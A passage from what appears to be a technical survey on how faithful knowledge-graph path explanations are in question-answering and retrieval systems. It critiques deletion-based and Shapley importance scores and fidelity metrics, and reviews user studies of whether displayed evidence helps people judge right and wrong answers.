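Leave-one-out importance fails when the graph contains the same information twice. Take the question about Justin Bieber's brother. One path goes through his father to Jaxon, and a single triple also names Jaxon as his sibling. Suppose a model gives "Jaxon" these invented probabilities:

| Paths in the graph | Probability of "Jaxon" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Father path only | 0.90 |
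| Sibling triple only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

The graph raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, but deleting either path alone changes nothing, so each has an importance of zero. A reader might conclude from these scores that the model ignored the graph. The influence appears only if someone deletes both paths together, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60.

The opposite error occurs within a path. Suppose the sibling triple is missing and the model needs both triples of the father path. Deleting either one lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so each triple has an importance of 0.60. The scores add up to 1.20, twice the path's total effect.

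Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both errors in the totals. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes them for retrieved documents. A document's value is the average amount it contributes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the documents. In the Bieber example, whichever path comes first adds 0.60 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.30. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) applies the method to the parts of a graph query, where the values add up to the total improvement from predicting missing links instead of only following stored ones.

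But the two triples of the father path would also get 0.30 each, because whichever is added second contributes the full 0.60. Shapley values are therefore the same for two paths that can replace each other and for two triples that only work together. Leave-one-out importance and sufficiency together distinguish these cases, because either redundant path restores the answer alone, while neither triple does.

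One score per path cannot fully describe the redundant case. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) measures an explanation's error by using it to predict the effects of many small changes, then averaging the squared differences between the predicted and real effects. Each Bieber path would need a score of zero to predict both single deletions correctly, but the scores would have to add up to 0.60 to predict the joint deletion.

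### What annotators thought of influential paths

SalKG (Chan et al., 2021) computes leave-one-out importance for individual paths or nodes. It also offers a method that takes less compute, using gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer's probability is to the numbers representing each path. SalKG reverses the sign of the score for wrong answer choices, so a path scores highly if it raises the probability of the right choice or lowers that of a wrong one. The score therefore measures how much a path helped, and a path that misled the model scores low even if it strongly influenced the answer.

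Chan and colleagues wanted the scores mainly for training. They labelled the top 10% of paths in each graph as useful and trained models to give them more attention. This alone often lowered accuracy. On OpenBookQA, accuracy with RoBERTa and the 2020 path model fell from 68.40% to 51.51%. A version that also learned when to disregard the graph reached 69.80%. Chan and colleagues consider an explanation good if it improves performance, but a path can have influenced the original model without being useful for training the next one.

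They also studied whether people find influential paths useful. They took a RoBERTa model with the path model's architecture and sampled 25 questions it answered correctly and 25 it got wrong. The paths came from ConceptNet, not from the generator. For each question, ten annotators rated how useful the paths with the highest, median and lowest scores were for predicting the model's answer, giving each path a rating from 0 (definitely not useful) to 2 (definitely useful).

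| Path's influence score | All questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| Median | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Lowest | 1.06 | 1.18 | 0.94 |

The three kinds of path were about equally useful to people, with the median path slightly ahead. The comparison is clearest for correct answers, because the reversed sign could complicate the results for wrong ones. For correct answers, the path that most supported the model's answer scored only 0.12 higher than the path that supported it least, which may even have counted against the answer. The standard deviation was more than 0.7 for each kind of path, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

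Choosing the most influential path therefore did not produce a noticeably more convincing explanation in this model. However, the annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance, and such noisy ratings can hide a modest relationship between influence and plausibility. The questions also came from the training set, so the model may have memorized some of the answers, in which case even its most influential path might have had little effect.

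A companion study compared whole graphs and found an average usefulness score of 0.929 for those that had helped the model and 0.935 for those that had not. But annotators saw only three randomly chosen paths from each graph, which could contain hundreds, so this result is weaker.

### Could the graph component answer alone?

A path can explain an answer only if the component that processes it has some say in the outcome. Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, test this by disconnecting the text encoder and checking whether the model still makes the same choices. Their LM-KG Fidelity is

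*F* = (1 / *N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> **1**[*y*<sub>i</sub> = *y*′<sub>i</sub>]

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the full model's choice for question *i*, *y*′<sub>i</sub> is its choice without the text encoder, and **1**[…] is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The score is the share of the *N* questions on which the two agree. It counts matching wrong answers too, as a test of faithfulness should.

Agreement was often low, so Zhai and Zubiaga added a second goal to training. Besides rewarding correct answers, their alignment method, LKDA, penalises differences between the probabilities that the model assigns with and without its text encoder:

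*L* = *L*<sub>answer</sub> + λ *D*(*P*, *P*′)

Here *P* and *P*′ are the two sets of probabilities, *D* measures how far each lies from their average, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives test results in percent before and after alignment. GreaseLM is a model that repeatedly passes information between text and graph.

| Model | CommonsenseQA: fidelity | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | OpenBookQA: fidelity | OpenBookQA: accuracy |
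|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 → 98.7 | 73.3 → 73.4 | 45.5 → 98.0 | 70.4 → 80.0 |
| GreaseLM | 40.7 → 98.0 | 74.2 → 74.2 | 62.7 → 99.6 | 71.6 → 82.4 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 → 95.0 | 71.1 → 71.2 | 73.0 → 97.4 | 67.4 → 66.6 |

The paper's text gives QA-GNN's initial fidelity on CommonsenseQA as 75.7%, but the reported gain of 58.9 points matches the 39.8% in the table.

Before alignment, QA-GNN's graph component matched the full model's choice on only two in five CommonsenseQA questions, compared with about one in five for random guessing, so a path taken from that component was a doubtful explanation for most answers. After alignment, the graph component could produce nearly all the answers alone, and accuracy did not fall except slightly with MHGRN on OpenBookQA.

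High fidelity is a form of sufficiency, so the redundancy problem also applies to whole components. If the text encoder alone could also produce the same answers, the model might not need the graph, yet fidelity would still be 98.7%. Detecting this requires a test that removes the graph instead. The text may also still influence the graph component, because QA-GNN uses a language model to decide which nodes to include.

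Fidelity also describes the graph component as a whole rather than any single path, so even a component that merely counted links, like the Graph Soft Counter, could agree perfectly with the full model. Zhai and Zubiaga therefore ran a second test, in which they removed information from nodes in order of their attention weights. With 10% removed, the original QA-GNN's accuracy stayed fairly steady, but the aligned version's fell by around 10%. Accuracy in the aligned models also fell faster than when information was removed from random nodes. After alignment, then, attention weights indicated which nodes mattered on average, but the test did not isolate individual paths.

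### Exact scores for one route into the answer

A graph encoder can also be designed to make each node's influence easy to calculate. *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder whose output is a sum with one term per node, so each node's contribution to that output is known exactly without extra computation. Each term depends on the node's own content and its distances from the other nodes.

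This exactness applies only to the encoder. The language model receives the encoder's output as a vector and the retrieved graph as text. A node could contribute almost nothing to the vector and still determine the answer because its name appears in the text.

Kor Sade and colleagues found evidence that the scores miss information needed to answer correctly. On STaRK-Prime, a set of biomedical questions, they gave Llama 3.1 8B text about only the 25 highest-scoring nodes. The share of questions with a correct first answer fell from 29.3% to 21.2% on graphs covering several hops, and from 28.5% to 25.7% on one-hop graphs. The highest-scoring nodes tended to lack direct links to one another, and low-scoring nodes, such as drug classes, connected them. But cutting the text removed all nodes outside the top 25, not just the connecting ones, so the drop does not isolate the effect of losing those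 connections.

### Deleting a node and generating a new answer

When a system gives a language model the graph as text, the simplest method is to delete part of it and generate the answer again. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) does this for multiple-choice medical questions. It builds a graph from medical articles, finds the shortest path between the entities in a question and turns that path into text. It then removes one node, relation or triple at a time and records whether the model picks a different option.

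One question asks whether a baby's underdeveloped lungs, caused by missing kidneys that left too little amniotic fluid, are an example of an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The model chose "association". The path ran from the lung condition through "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn" to the lack of fluid. When Balanos and colleagues deleted the middle node, the model's answer changed to "sequence". The explanation shown to the user therefore describes this node as "the most important condition for answering the question".

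The correct answer is "sequence", because doctors call this condition the Potter sequence. The node may well have influenced the model by leading it to the wrong answer. A patient or student could easily mistake the system's message for a medical reason.

Removing a triple had the greatest effect more often than removing a node or a relation. It did so in 57 of 128 examples from the medical exam set MedMCQA and 23 of 37 from MMLU, a broader set of exam questions. This is unsurprising, since a triple contains more information than a single node or relation.

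Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, extend the approach to free-text answers. If *a*<sub>0</sub> is the original answer and *a*<sub>u</sub> the answer after removing *u*, the importance of *u* is

importance(*u*) = 1 − sim(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>u</sub>)

where sim is the similarity of the two answers after an embedding model converts them to vectors. The system then divides every score by the highest score for that question. The top element always gets 1, even if removing it barely changed the answer, so a reader who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether the graph mattered.

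XGRAG deals with one kind of redundancy by merging nodes such as "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch" before it deletes anything. Without this step, removing one node leaves the same information under another name. On "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", merging raised XGRAG's F1, its agreement with a set of reference labels, from 0.41 to 0.71. Merging does not help when two different paths lead to the same answer, as with the Bieber paths.

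### Labels that reward resemblance

XGRAG's main result is a 14.81% relative improvement in F1 over RAG-Ex, a method that deletes pieces of ordinary text. On questions about stories and trivia, XGRAG had an F1 of 0.62 when it removed nodes, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex when it removed words. When XGRAG removed relations instead, its F1 was 0.52, below RAG-Ex's score.

What these numbers mean depends on the reference labels. Nobody knew which elements had influenced each answer, so Li and colleagues labelled an element as important if its own text resembled the answer:

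reference(*u*) = sim(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *u*)

Elements above a threshold count as important. In one example, the answer is that two characters set off to wash clothes, so "Clothes" is an important node.

Suppose a language model learned this story in training and would give the same answer without the graph. Deleting "Clothes" doesn't change the answer, so XGRAG correctly gives the node a score of zero. The reference still labels the node important, so the evaluation counts that score as an error. Now suppose a model answers the question about the currency used in Paris by following the path through France. Deleting "France" could change the answer, but "France" may not resemble "euro" closely enough to count as important. The evaluation would then penalize XGRAG for finding a node that the model needed.

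A program could even get a perfect score without testing the model, by comparing each element with the answer and applying the same threshold as the reference. The 14.81% improvement is therefore evidence that XGRAG finds elements resembling the answer, but it cannot establish that the model relied on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may introduce bias and propose human labels as one remedy. Human labels would identify relevant elements better, but people cannot see which facts a model used either.

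They also report that, among the statistically significant results, XGRAG's scores often correlate strongly with how many links a node has. Some correlation is likely whatever the model does, because deleting a well-connected node also deletes all its links and so removes more of the prompt.

A better reference would be a system whose answers depend on the graph in a known way. For example, when a program answers by executing a query, removing a necessary triple must change the result, so researchers could check whether an explanation method finds that triple. They could also add two redundant paths to the graph and check whether the method detects both.

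### Cost, chance and broken inputs

Leave-one-out importance requires one run with the full graph and one for each piece. Looking for redundancy costs much more:

| Method | Runs for *n* pieces | Runs for 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 21 |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair | 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 211 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 1,048,576 |

Deleting graph elements instead of words keeps *n* small. KGRAG-Ex needed an average of 19 or 20 calls to the language model per question, compared with 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex when it removed five tokens at a time. The choice of retrieval system also affects the amount of computation. XGRAG uses LightRAG, which needs fewer than 100 tokens to retrieve evidence for a question, whereas the system named GraphRAG needs about 610,000. Sampling a limited number of combinations also reduces computation. KG-SMILE (Zehtabi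 Sabeti Moghaddam, 2025) makes many controlled changes and fits a weighted linear model to the results. This can reveal joint effects that single deletions miss, but a linear model still gives each element only one score.

Random variation is a more basic problem for generated answers. A language model can word its answer differently each time, so 1 − sim may be above zero even when nothing has changed. Multiple-choice answers avoid differences in wording, but the chosen option can still vary. If each run independently had a 5% chance of switching options by chance alone, 20 deletions would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

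To separate the effect of a deletion from the usual variation between answers, researchers can generate several answers from the unaltered graph and count only changes larger than that variation. Neither KGRAG-Ex nor XGRAG includes this control in its main experiments. If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can instead compare the original answer's probability before and after each deletion, without sampling a new answer. KG-SMILE's evaluation includes measures of stability and consistency, which are also relevant to this variation.

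Deletion can also produce an input unlike anything the model normally receives. In the medical example, removing the middle node left a relation pointing at nothing. Removing only the relation "has risk factor" also changed the answer to "sequence", but when Balanos and colleagues removed its whole triple, the answer stayed "association". If the missing relation alone had changed the answer, the larger deletion should have changed it too. The broken path may have affected the model more than the missing fact did, or the difference may have been chance.

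Replacing a fact with another well-formed fact avoids broken text but, as with the swapped currency, does not show that the model needed the original fact. Training a model on graphs with random gaps would make such gaps familiar input, but the results would then apply to the retrained model rather than the original one. XGRAG can also replace an entity's name with a synonym, which could serve as a control because it changes the wording but keeps the fact. If the synonym changes the answer as much as deleting the node does, the deletion score is poor evidence that the model relied on the fact.

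## Whether people judge answers better when they see the evidence

Developers display paths so that people can decide which answers to trust. Studies of whether this works measure how much people like an explanation, how well they can predict what the model will do (simulatability), and how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another. For example, readers could like a fluent path to a wrong answer, and the path could also make them less likely to notice the error.

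People usually say they like explanations. Some evidence suggests that explanations also help them spot wrong answers, but most of it comes from studies of text. The main study of graph paths was small, and most of the predictions in it were correct.

### Liking an explanation

*QA2Explanation* (Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh, 2020) reports a survey of 80 people about a system that answers questions from the knowledge graph DBpedia. The system identifies the entities in a question, matches the wording to a relation, and builds a query. After each of these stages, the system uses a template sentence to tell the user what happened, for instance that it linked "Tesla" in "Did Tesla win a nobel prize in physics?" to an entry in the graph. The explanations describe the stages but don't show a path.

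Respondents saw the same ten questions twice, first without explanations and then with them. Each time, they rated whether the answer seemed justified, whether they had learned how the system works, whether they felt involved, and whether they would accept the system. Ratings rose on all four scales.

This does not show that the explanations helped anyone judge an answer. Some of the ten questions had wrong answers, and the published charts combine these with the right ones, so the explanations may have made people more accepting of both. Everyone also saw the version without explanations first, which made the survey's purpose easy to guess. The survey seems to have used only questions for which the system chose a suitable template. In a separate test, it chose a suitable template only 64%, 60% and 49% of the time for the three stages, so real users would often see a misleading sentence.

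*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) measured how much people liked explanations made from actual graph paths. Two life-science graduates rated ten pairs of explanations of why a drug might treat a disease. One in each pair came from the paper's system, REx, and the other from the path-walking model MINERVA. The ratings favoured REx in every pair. The graduates could look up references, so their ratings probably reflect more than the explanations' fluency, but they did not have to decide whether any prediction was right.

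### Predicting whether the model will be right

In the usual test of simulatability, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) gave people the easier task of predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

The explanations broke a question into simpler ones. For "Who is the mother of the Texas business man that co-founded Ignite! Learning?", the first sub-question is who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and the second is who his mother is (Barbara Bush). Each sub-question corresponds roughly to one hop of a path, although the model, T5-Base, used text rather than a graph.

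Fifty participants judged 100 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly, so guessing would score 50%. Every participant worked under all five conditions, with different questions in each.

| What participants saw besides the question | Accuracy of their predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 58.2% |
| The answer and the sub-questions | 56.6% |
| The answer, the sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 63.5% |
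| The sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 53.1% |
| The sub-questions, the model's answers to them and the source text | 57.0% |

The 63.5% was significantly higher than every other result. The gain came from participants rejecting more of the model's wrong answers. They accepted roughly 67% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, but 55% when they saw the full explanation. Their acceptance of right answers barely changed, at about 83% with the answer alone and 82% with the full explanation. A wrong sub-answer was a useful warning because the model got 85% of sub-questions right when its main answer was right, but only 64% when its main answer was wrong.

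When participants could not see the model's main answer, they did little better than chance, so the study is better evidence about judging answers than about predicting them. Xie and colleagues put each sub-question to the model separately, so the sub-answers don't record how the model reached its main answer. They can show that the model lacks a necessary fact, but not that the main answer depended on that fact.

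The benefit also required good sub-questions, which Xie and colleagues took from an earlier project. With sub-questions from three automatic systems, accuracy was between 53.1% and 58.3%, no better than with the answer alone. Thirty other participants ranked the explanations by quality, and their preferences did not match these accuracy results. They found explanations from the ONUS system more relevant and informative than those from DecompRC, but people made better predictions with DecompRC's (57.7% against 53.1%).

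### Why the share of right answers matters

A person's accuracy at judging answers depends partly on how many of the answers are right. Let *r* be the share of right answers in a study, *A*<sub>right</sub> the share of right answers that people accept, and *A*<sub>wrong</sub> the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

accuracy = *r* · *A*<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *r*) · (1 − *A*<sub>wrong</sub>)

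Suppose an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong answers 20 percentage points more often. If half the answers are right, the accuracy of people's judgments doesn't change. If three-quarters are right, it rises by 10 points, even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap *A*<sub>right</sub> − *A*<sub>wrong</sub> stays the same in both cases, so it is a better measure of whether an explanation helps people tell them apart.

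A real improvement can also fail to show up in the accuracy figure. T5-Base answered about 91% of the questions in Xie and colleagues' full set correctly. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates on that set as in the study, they would judge about 79% of the answers correctly with or without the sub-answers. Accepting every answer would raise that to about 91%. The sub-answers would be useful mainly where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

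### Certainty without a comparison

*Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2023) tested how people judge answers from a system called Explaignn. The system collects facts from Wikidata and from text, tables and infoboxes, narrows them down in steps, and computes its answer from the facts that remain. Crowd workers saw the answer with five supporting facts written as short texts. They decided whether the answer was right, then said whether they were certain and why.

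The researchers sampled 1,200 cases, half of which the system had answered correctly. They kept 771 after removing those in which workers had relied on prior knowledge or common sense or had found the question unclear.

| | Judged correctly | Judged incorrectly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker certain | 63.2% | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| Worker uncertain | 12.9% | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| All cases | 76.1% | 23.9% | 100% |

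Workers who felt certain after reading the evidence were right 79.2% of the time (63.2 / 79.8), compared with about 64% when they felt uncertain. The first figure is only three points above their overall accuracy because they felt certain in about four cases out of five.

The 50% expected from guessing may not be a fair baseline for the 76.1%, because removing 429 cases may have changed the balance of right and wrong answers. In the most extreme case, if all 429 were wrong answers, a worker who accepted every answer would have scored 77.8% on the rest. The true balance is probably much closer to even, but Christmann and colleagues do not report it. They also had no group that saw only the answers, so the study cannot show how much the evidence helped.

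Two cases suggest how evidence can help. In one, the question was about Christy Plunkett, but the displayed facts listed Allison Janney as playing Bonnie Plunkett, and the worker confidently rejected the answer. In the other, none of the displayed facts included Rivaldo's club in 1999, and the worker was appropriately uncertain.

### Experts shown graph paths

In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study of graph paths with experts. Their model, TxGNN, predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease and shows paths through a medical knowledge graph that connect each drug to the disease. This task differs from answering questions in ordinary language, but the explanations are of the same kind.

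Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each assessed 16 predictions, for a total of 192 trials. When the experts could see the paths, their accuracy rose by 46% (p = 0.044) and their confidence by 49% (p = 0.004), and they took longer to decide.

These gains are hard to interpret because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so an expert who accepted every prediction would have scored 75%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if it rose by 46%, it was below 69% without the paths, or below 54% if the rise is in percentage points. Either way, the experts had been rejecting many correct predictions, and paths that only made them more willing to accept predictions would have raised their accuracy. Only 48 trials involved a wrong prediction, too few to establish whether the paths also helped experts catch errors. The larger rise in confidence would be a concern if it also occurred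 in those trials.

TxGNN has an advantage over most systems with user studies because Huang and colleagues also tested whether the displayed links influence the model. A standard measure of predictive performance fell from 0.890 to 0.886 when the model used only the links its explainer rated important, about 15% of the total, and to 0.628 when it used only the other links. The important links were therefore nearly sufficient to maintain performance on average, though this does not establish that each path an expert saw was faithful.

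### Explanations that warn and explanations that persuade

An explanation can help people by making an answer's flaws explicit. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of written responses to a query, one deliberately worse, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with explanations, which listed supporting passages, linked individual statements to sources, or identified missing aspects of the topic, and chose again.

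Workers chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them. In 69 cases, a worker switched from the worse response to the better one. Links for individual statements caused the most switches (27), followed by lists of passages (23) and notes on missing aspects (19).

But every explanation was truthful. A response written from a language model's memory came with a notice that it had no traceable origin, so workers only had to read the notice. They still failed to choose the better response 45% of the time, sometimes because the worse one seemed clearer or more practical. Being asked the same question twice may also have encouraged workers to change their minds. Six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

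A system that displays a path to its own wrong answer gives no such warning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this harder case in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

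| What participants saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

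Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and written reasoning increase false trust, and that only the two-sided explanation truly helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was larger with every kind of explanation than without one, and was practically the same for full reasoning and two-sided arguments. The reasoning summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

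Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. The two-sided explanation lowered it by about seven points. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, both differences could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are promising, but this study does not establish that they work better than the others.

For the helpfulness ratings, participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83.0%, although a different model had written it afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. The full reasoning scored lowest, even though DeepSeek R1 had produced it before answering. People evidently cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it describes the process behind an answer.

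Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning may have made them suspicious of answers that were in fact wrong.

### Graphs that are quicker to read

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, compared graphs with text directly, but their graphs contain reasoning steps rather than facts from a knowledge graph. Four language models each write three solutions to a problem. The system then merges equivalent steps and labels each step with the number of solutions that contain it. The reader sees the best-supported reasoning for the majority answer next to the best-supported reasoning for a competing answer.

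Eighteen graduate students each worked on six questions about tax law, medicine or short stories. They saw two questions as graphs, two as the full set of 12 solutions with a vote count, and two as a debate between models. For each question, they had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and the step where the competing answers diverged.

| Format | Accuracy | Median time per question | Median effort (1–5) |
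|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
| Solutions with vote count | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would prefer the graphs in future. The graphs required significantly less effort than the solutions with a vote count. People were also faster with the graphs, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The graph format left out the full solutions, so people may have been faster simply because they had less to read.

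The accuracy figures measure how well the students understood the reasoning, not whether they could tell if an answer was right. Parulekar and colleagues could also have tested the second, since half the majority answers were wrong. In one of their examples, about a newborn with an abdominal wall defect, six of the 12 solutions misidentified the defect, and the graph showed that six solutions supported this wrong step. A reader could easily take that number as a sign that the step was correct.

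### How far results from text apply to paths

Few of these studies used paths from a knowledge graph, and fewer still compared them with a display of the answer alone.

| Study | What people saw | What the study measured | Comparison without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekarpour and colleagues | Template sentences about a graph-based system | Liking | Yes, always shown first |
| *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* | Graph paths | Liking | No |
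| Xie and colleagues | Sub-questions and sub-answers | Predicting whether the model is right | Yes |
| Christmann and colleagues | Facts from a graph, text and tables | Judging correctness | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Graph paths | Judging correctness | Yes |
| Łajewska and Balog | Sources and notes on missing information | Choosing the better response | Yes, always shown first |
| Palod and colleagues | Written reasoning and arguments | Judging correctness | Yes |
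| Parulekar and colleagues | Graphs of reasoning steps | Understanding the reasoning | No |

The sub-answers in Xie and colleagues' study are the closest text equivalent to a path. A wrong entity in the middle of a path should alert readers much as a wrong sub-answer does, if they know enough to recognise the mistake. But a path can also consist entirely of true triples and still end at a wrong answer, in which case readers have to notice that the triples do not establish the answer.

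Paths might mislead people less than written arguments because they contain no persuasive prose. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. A triple that links to its origin partly serves as a source. But a path looks like a database record, so people may trust it more than they should, particularly if a language model wrote one of its triples.

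Paths may also be too hard to read to have much effect in either direction. Raters found few of the paths that one older graph-based model displayed relevant, and annotators of another model found its most influential paths no more useful than the rest. The studies of text are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about paths, such as that people will accept more answers of every kind when they see them, but the effects could be quite different in size.

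### Designing a better study

A sound study would include enough wrong answers, ideally half, and report separately how often people accept right answers and wrong ones. One group would see only the answer, a second would see the answer with its path, and a third would see the answer with an irrelevant path, to check whether seeing any path makes people more trusting. Participants should not be able to answer the questions from memory, or the path will make little difference.

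The study should also include fluent but misleading paths. The two stadium paths for the 1946 World Series question are a realistic example, because a reader who does not follow baseball has no way to choose between Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The study could show some participants the first answer with its path and others the second, then compare how often each group accepts its answer. Other misleading paths could contain one false triple, or reach a right answer by coincidence, like the path through Los Angeles to "natural causes". Readers should accept that last answer only if they have a better reason than the path, so the study should ask them to judge the path and the answer separately.

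Several studies have useful features to borrow. In *Graphionale* (2026), which compares graphs with written rationales, participants answer before they see the rationale and can then revise their answer, so researchers can see whether the rationale moved them towards the right answer or away from it. *Graphionale* also pairs 5 of its 15 questions with wrong model answers. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) inserts errors into solutions to mathematics problems, so researchers know which errors participants should find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately measures whether people notice a reasoning error, agree with the conclusion and trust the response, since a person can notice an error and still agree.

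Such a study would have to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose an explanation really lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%, as the two-sided arguments appeared to. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 730 independent judgements of wrong answers in each condition. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would take more than 180 people per condition, compared with 25 in Palod and colleagues' study.

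Even a large study of this kind would not test faithfulness, because a path can help people judge an answer whether or not the model used it. To test faithfulness, researchers could return to simulatability and ask participants to predict what happens when the graph changes. For example, participants could see the path from Paris to France to the euro and predict what the system will answer without the link between France and the euro. The researchers would then delete that link and run the system. A participant who expects the answer to disappear will be right if the system executes the path as a query, but wrong if a language model answers "euro" from memory. In the second case, the displayed path will have misled the participant about how the system works.
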